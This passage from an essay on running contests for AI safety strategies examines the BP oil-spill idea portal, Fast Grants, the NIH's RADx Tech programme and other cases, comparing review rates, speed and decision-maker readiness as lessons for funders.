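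A contest for AI strategies could use the same two stages. One group would describe, say, four ways transformative AI might arrive, and entrants would then explain how their plans would fare in each. This would answer part of Ord's objection to planning for a single date. Entrants would also be less tempted to assume convenient facts, which was Kokotajlo's worry about the worldbuilding contest, because they would not choose the futures themselves.

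### 123,000 ideas for an oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig left a BP well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP asked the public for ideas within a week, according to Scientific American's *Tapping the crowd for technologies*, and later set up a website to collect them. Machine Design's *BP's other problem* reports that by the end of June people were sending 4,000 to 5,000 ideas a day.

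IMechE's *BP's oil cleanup website raises 120,000 ideas* reports that a team of 14 people evaluated and tested the ideas. If they had split 4,500 suggestions equally and worked for eight hours, each person would have had about 90 seconds per suggestion. They may have had help with the first sorting, but they can't have studied most of the suggestions closely.

About 80,000 of the 123,000 ideas were for stopping the leak and 43,000 were for cleaning up the oil. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, reports that 470 ideas passed the first screening. Cortez gives BP's account of the programme in *Alternative Response Technologies Progressing Learnings*, and Cortez's slides show that all 470 were clean-up ideas, so the pass rate is easier to interpret as a share of the 43,000 clean-up ideas than of all 123,000.

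| Stage | Clean-up ideas | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 43,000 | |
| Worth considering for a field test | 470 | 1.1% |
| Formally evaluated or tested | About 100 | 21% |
| Recommended for use, according to Cortez | At least 45 | 45% |
| Used during the response, according to NOAA | About 30 | 67% |

The team reviewed nearly 1,000 clean-up ideas for each one it recommended. A BP manager told UPI (2010) that less than 1% of the suggestions had any value. Yet a few dozen useful tools may have been worth the effort in an emergency that was costing billions of dollars, especially since the public supplied the ideas for free.

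The 80,000 suggestions for stopping the leak seem to have achieved much less. BP's engineers came up with the cap that stopped the flow in July, although hundreds and perhaps thousands of members of the public had suggested something similar, according to a BP manager quoted by Federal News Network. Similarly, most entries to the Alignment Research Center's smaller ELK contest covered familiar ideas. Outsiders contributed more to the clean-up, perhaps because it consisted of many smaller jobs, such as separating oil from water and cleaning sand, and someone with experience of only one could still help.

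The Coast Guard and other agencies ran a parallel scheme that asked for short papers instead of suggestions on a website. According to a document from the Senate Commerce Committee, reviewers at the first screening could find a clear benefit in an idea, send it to the agency best placed to investigate it, or decide that it was of no immediate use. Sending entries to the right specialists would be valuable in a contest for safety strategies, where an entry on export controls and one on computer security need reviewers with very different expertise.

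Researchers who later evaluated the Coast Guard's scheme found that they had to examine BP's as well to do so properly. Their report, *Institutionalizing Emerging Technology Assessment Process into National Incident Response*, is about making this kind of screening a regular part of the national response to disasters. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, also studied the process and recommended improvements. This work came too late to help during the spill, when BP had to recruit reviewers and build its website while suggestions were already arriving.

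A prize contest held after the emergency attracted far fewer entries, but its organisers took a much larger share of them seriously. More than 350 teams competed to find faster ways of removing oil from the sea surface, and the organisers tested the ten best proposals at a government facility, according to the White House (2011). That is about one in 35, compared with one in 430 for BP's clean-up ideas. Entrants had more time to prepare, and having to build a working machine presumably discouraged people with undeveloped ideas.

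### Covid-19 grants within 48 hours

In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the NIH, the American funder of medical research, was moving too slowly on Covid-19. They agreed in a five-minute phone call to start a funding programme, according to Fortune (2023), and launched Fast Grants about ten days later.

Academic scientists already working on Covid-19 could apply for $10,000 to $500,000. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that reviewers had 48 hours to decide and commit the money. The work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, and the scientists had to release their results before peer review. The requests for AI safety proposals lack a similar question about how soon the work could help.

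The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week, according to RealKM (2021). In 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 per grant. By 2021, at least 356 scientific papers had credited the programme.

Cowen, Collison and their colleague Patrick Hsu then surveyed the scientists they had funded. According to an excerpt published on Marginal Revolution as *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 32% of respondents thought the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One example is SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale University, whose developers couldn't get money in time from their own School of Public Health.

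Few AI safety funders have asked their recipients this question, so even a rough answer is useful. But the founders ran the survey themselves and asked only people they had funded. They could have checked the 64% figure by also asking some of the thousands of applicants they turned down.

### Choosing Covid-19 tests in stages

The NIH launched a programme called RADx in late April 2020 in response to the Covid-19 emergency. One part of it, RADx Tech, looked for new tests. GovCIO Media's *NIH Launches Competition to Accelerate COVID-19 Testing* gives the aim as tens of millions of tests by August. Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels*, explain that the NIH could not use its normal review process, which can take four to six months, so it set up two panels whose members had business as well as scientific experience.

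A proposal that looked viable got a "deep dive", in which specialists usually spent one or two weeks examining the technology and the company behind it. The same specialists then worked with the company for about a month to remove the biggest risks. Companies that succeeded could get much larger contracts for regulatory studies and manufacturing, so the NIH spent large sums only on tests that had already shown promise. The first seven tests to reach the manufacturing stage received a total of $248.7 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH picks 7 COVID-19 diagnostic tests in 'Shark Tank' competition*.

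*RADx Initiative* reports that the programme received 824 complete applications across two calls, in 2020 and 2021. It funded 47 projects in the first phase and gave 50 companies second-phase contracts, so some companies presumably had products that were ready to skip the first phase.

NIH's *RADx Accomplishments Overview* (2024) says the programme took new tests from validation to use in less than eight months, a process that usually takes years. That is impressive, but a test could fit that description and still arrive as late as December, four months after the original target. The figures also come from the organisation that ran the programme, and they don't show how many of the tests would have reached the market without it. Companies already had a strong commercial incentive to develop them.

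### How closely the cases resemble AI

| | Was a decision-maker waiting? | Could people test ideas quickly? | How much time was there? | Did experts agree on the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the euro | Not publicly | No | Unknown, and the event might never happen | Mostly on devaluation, but not on secrecy or whether to leave |
| Nuclear-waste warnings | Yes, the Department of Energy | No | Years to prepare | On the danger, but not on future societies |
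| Oil spill | Yes, BP and the Coast Guard | Yes | Weeks or months | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Yes, funders with money to spend | Yes, for tests | Months | Largely |
| Strategy for transformative AI | Seldom | Only some modules | Perhaps two to four years | No |

Ideas seem to have been much more likely to be used when a decision-maker was ready to act on them. BP could take a promising idea straight to its clean-up crews, and the NIH could offer a manufacturing contract. Wolfson had no such decision-maker, and his winner is the only one with no known user, although Greece's decision to stay in the euro may be enough to explain that. Most AI safety contests have also lacked a decision-maker ready to act. The Future Fund's would have been an exception, because the fund intended to change its own spending if an essay persuaded it.

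The oil spill is a poor model for strategies mainly because testing was so easy. BP could try a new skimmer on real oil and lose little if it failed. Reviewers could pass a doubtful idea to the next stage because a test would soon show whether it worked. Nobody can test a joint pause in this way, so the first judgment of an AI strategy may also be the last. The comparison works better for modules, and RADx's stages would suit a search for ways to detect hidden training runs. A funder could pay 20 teams for a month's work, test their methods on data centres whose owners had agreed to hide something, and give larger contracts to the few teams that succeeded.

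The nuclear-waste panels had the same difficulty with evidence as AI strategists but far more time. Sandia published its report on future societies in December 1991 and its report on markers in November 1993. If an AI organiser took the same 23 months between stages, someone who expected transformative AI in three years would have 13 months left to use the result. Wolfson's whole contest took less than nine months. The two emergencies had shorter deadlines, but missing them was less serious than it would be for an AI safety strategy, which may have no later use. A Covid-19 test that arrived two months late still helped people, and a skimmer that missed one spill could be used on the next.

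Experts' agreement on the problem is probably the hardest feature to reproduce. The RADx panels may have argued about individual applications, but everyone wanted tests that were accurate, fast and easy to manufacture. Even the economists who attacked Bootle's plan shared most of his account of what happens when a currency falls. When they disagreed, they could point to past cases. Judges of AI strategies have no past cases of transformative AI to cite. Open Philanthropy's judges disagreed so widely about the risk of catastrophe that one judge could reasonably reject a plan that suited another.
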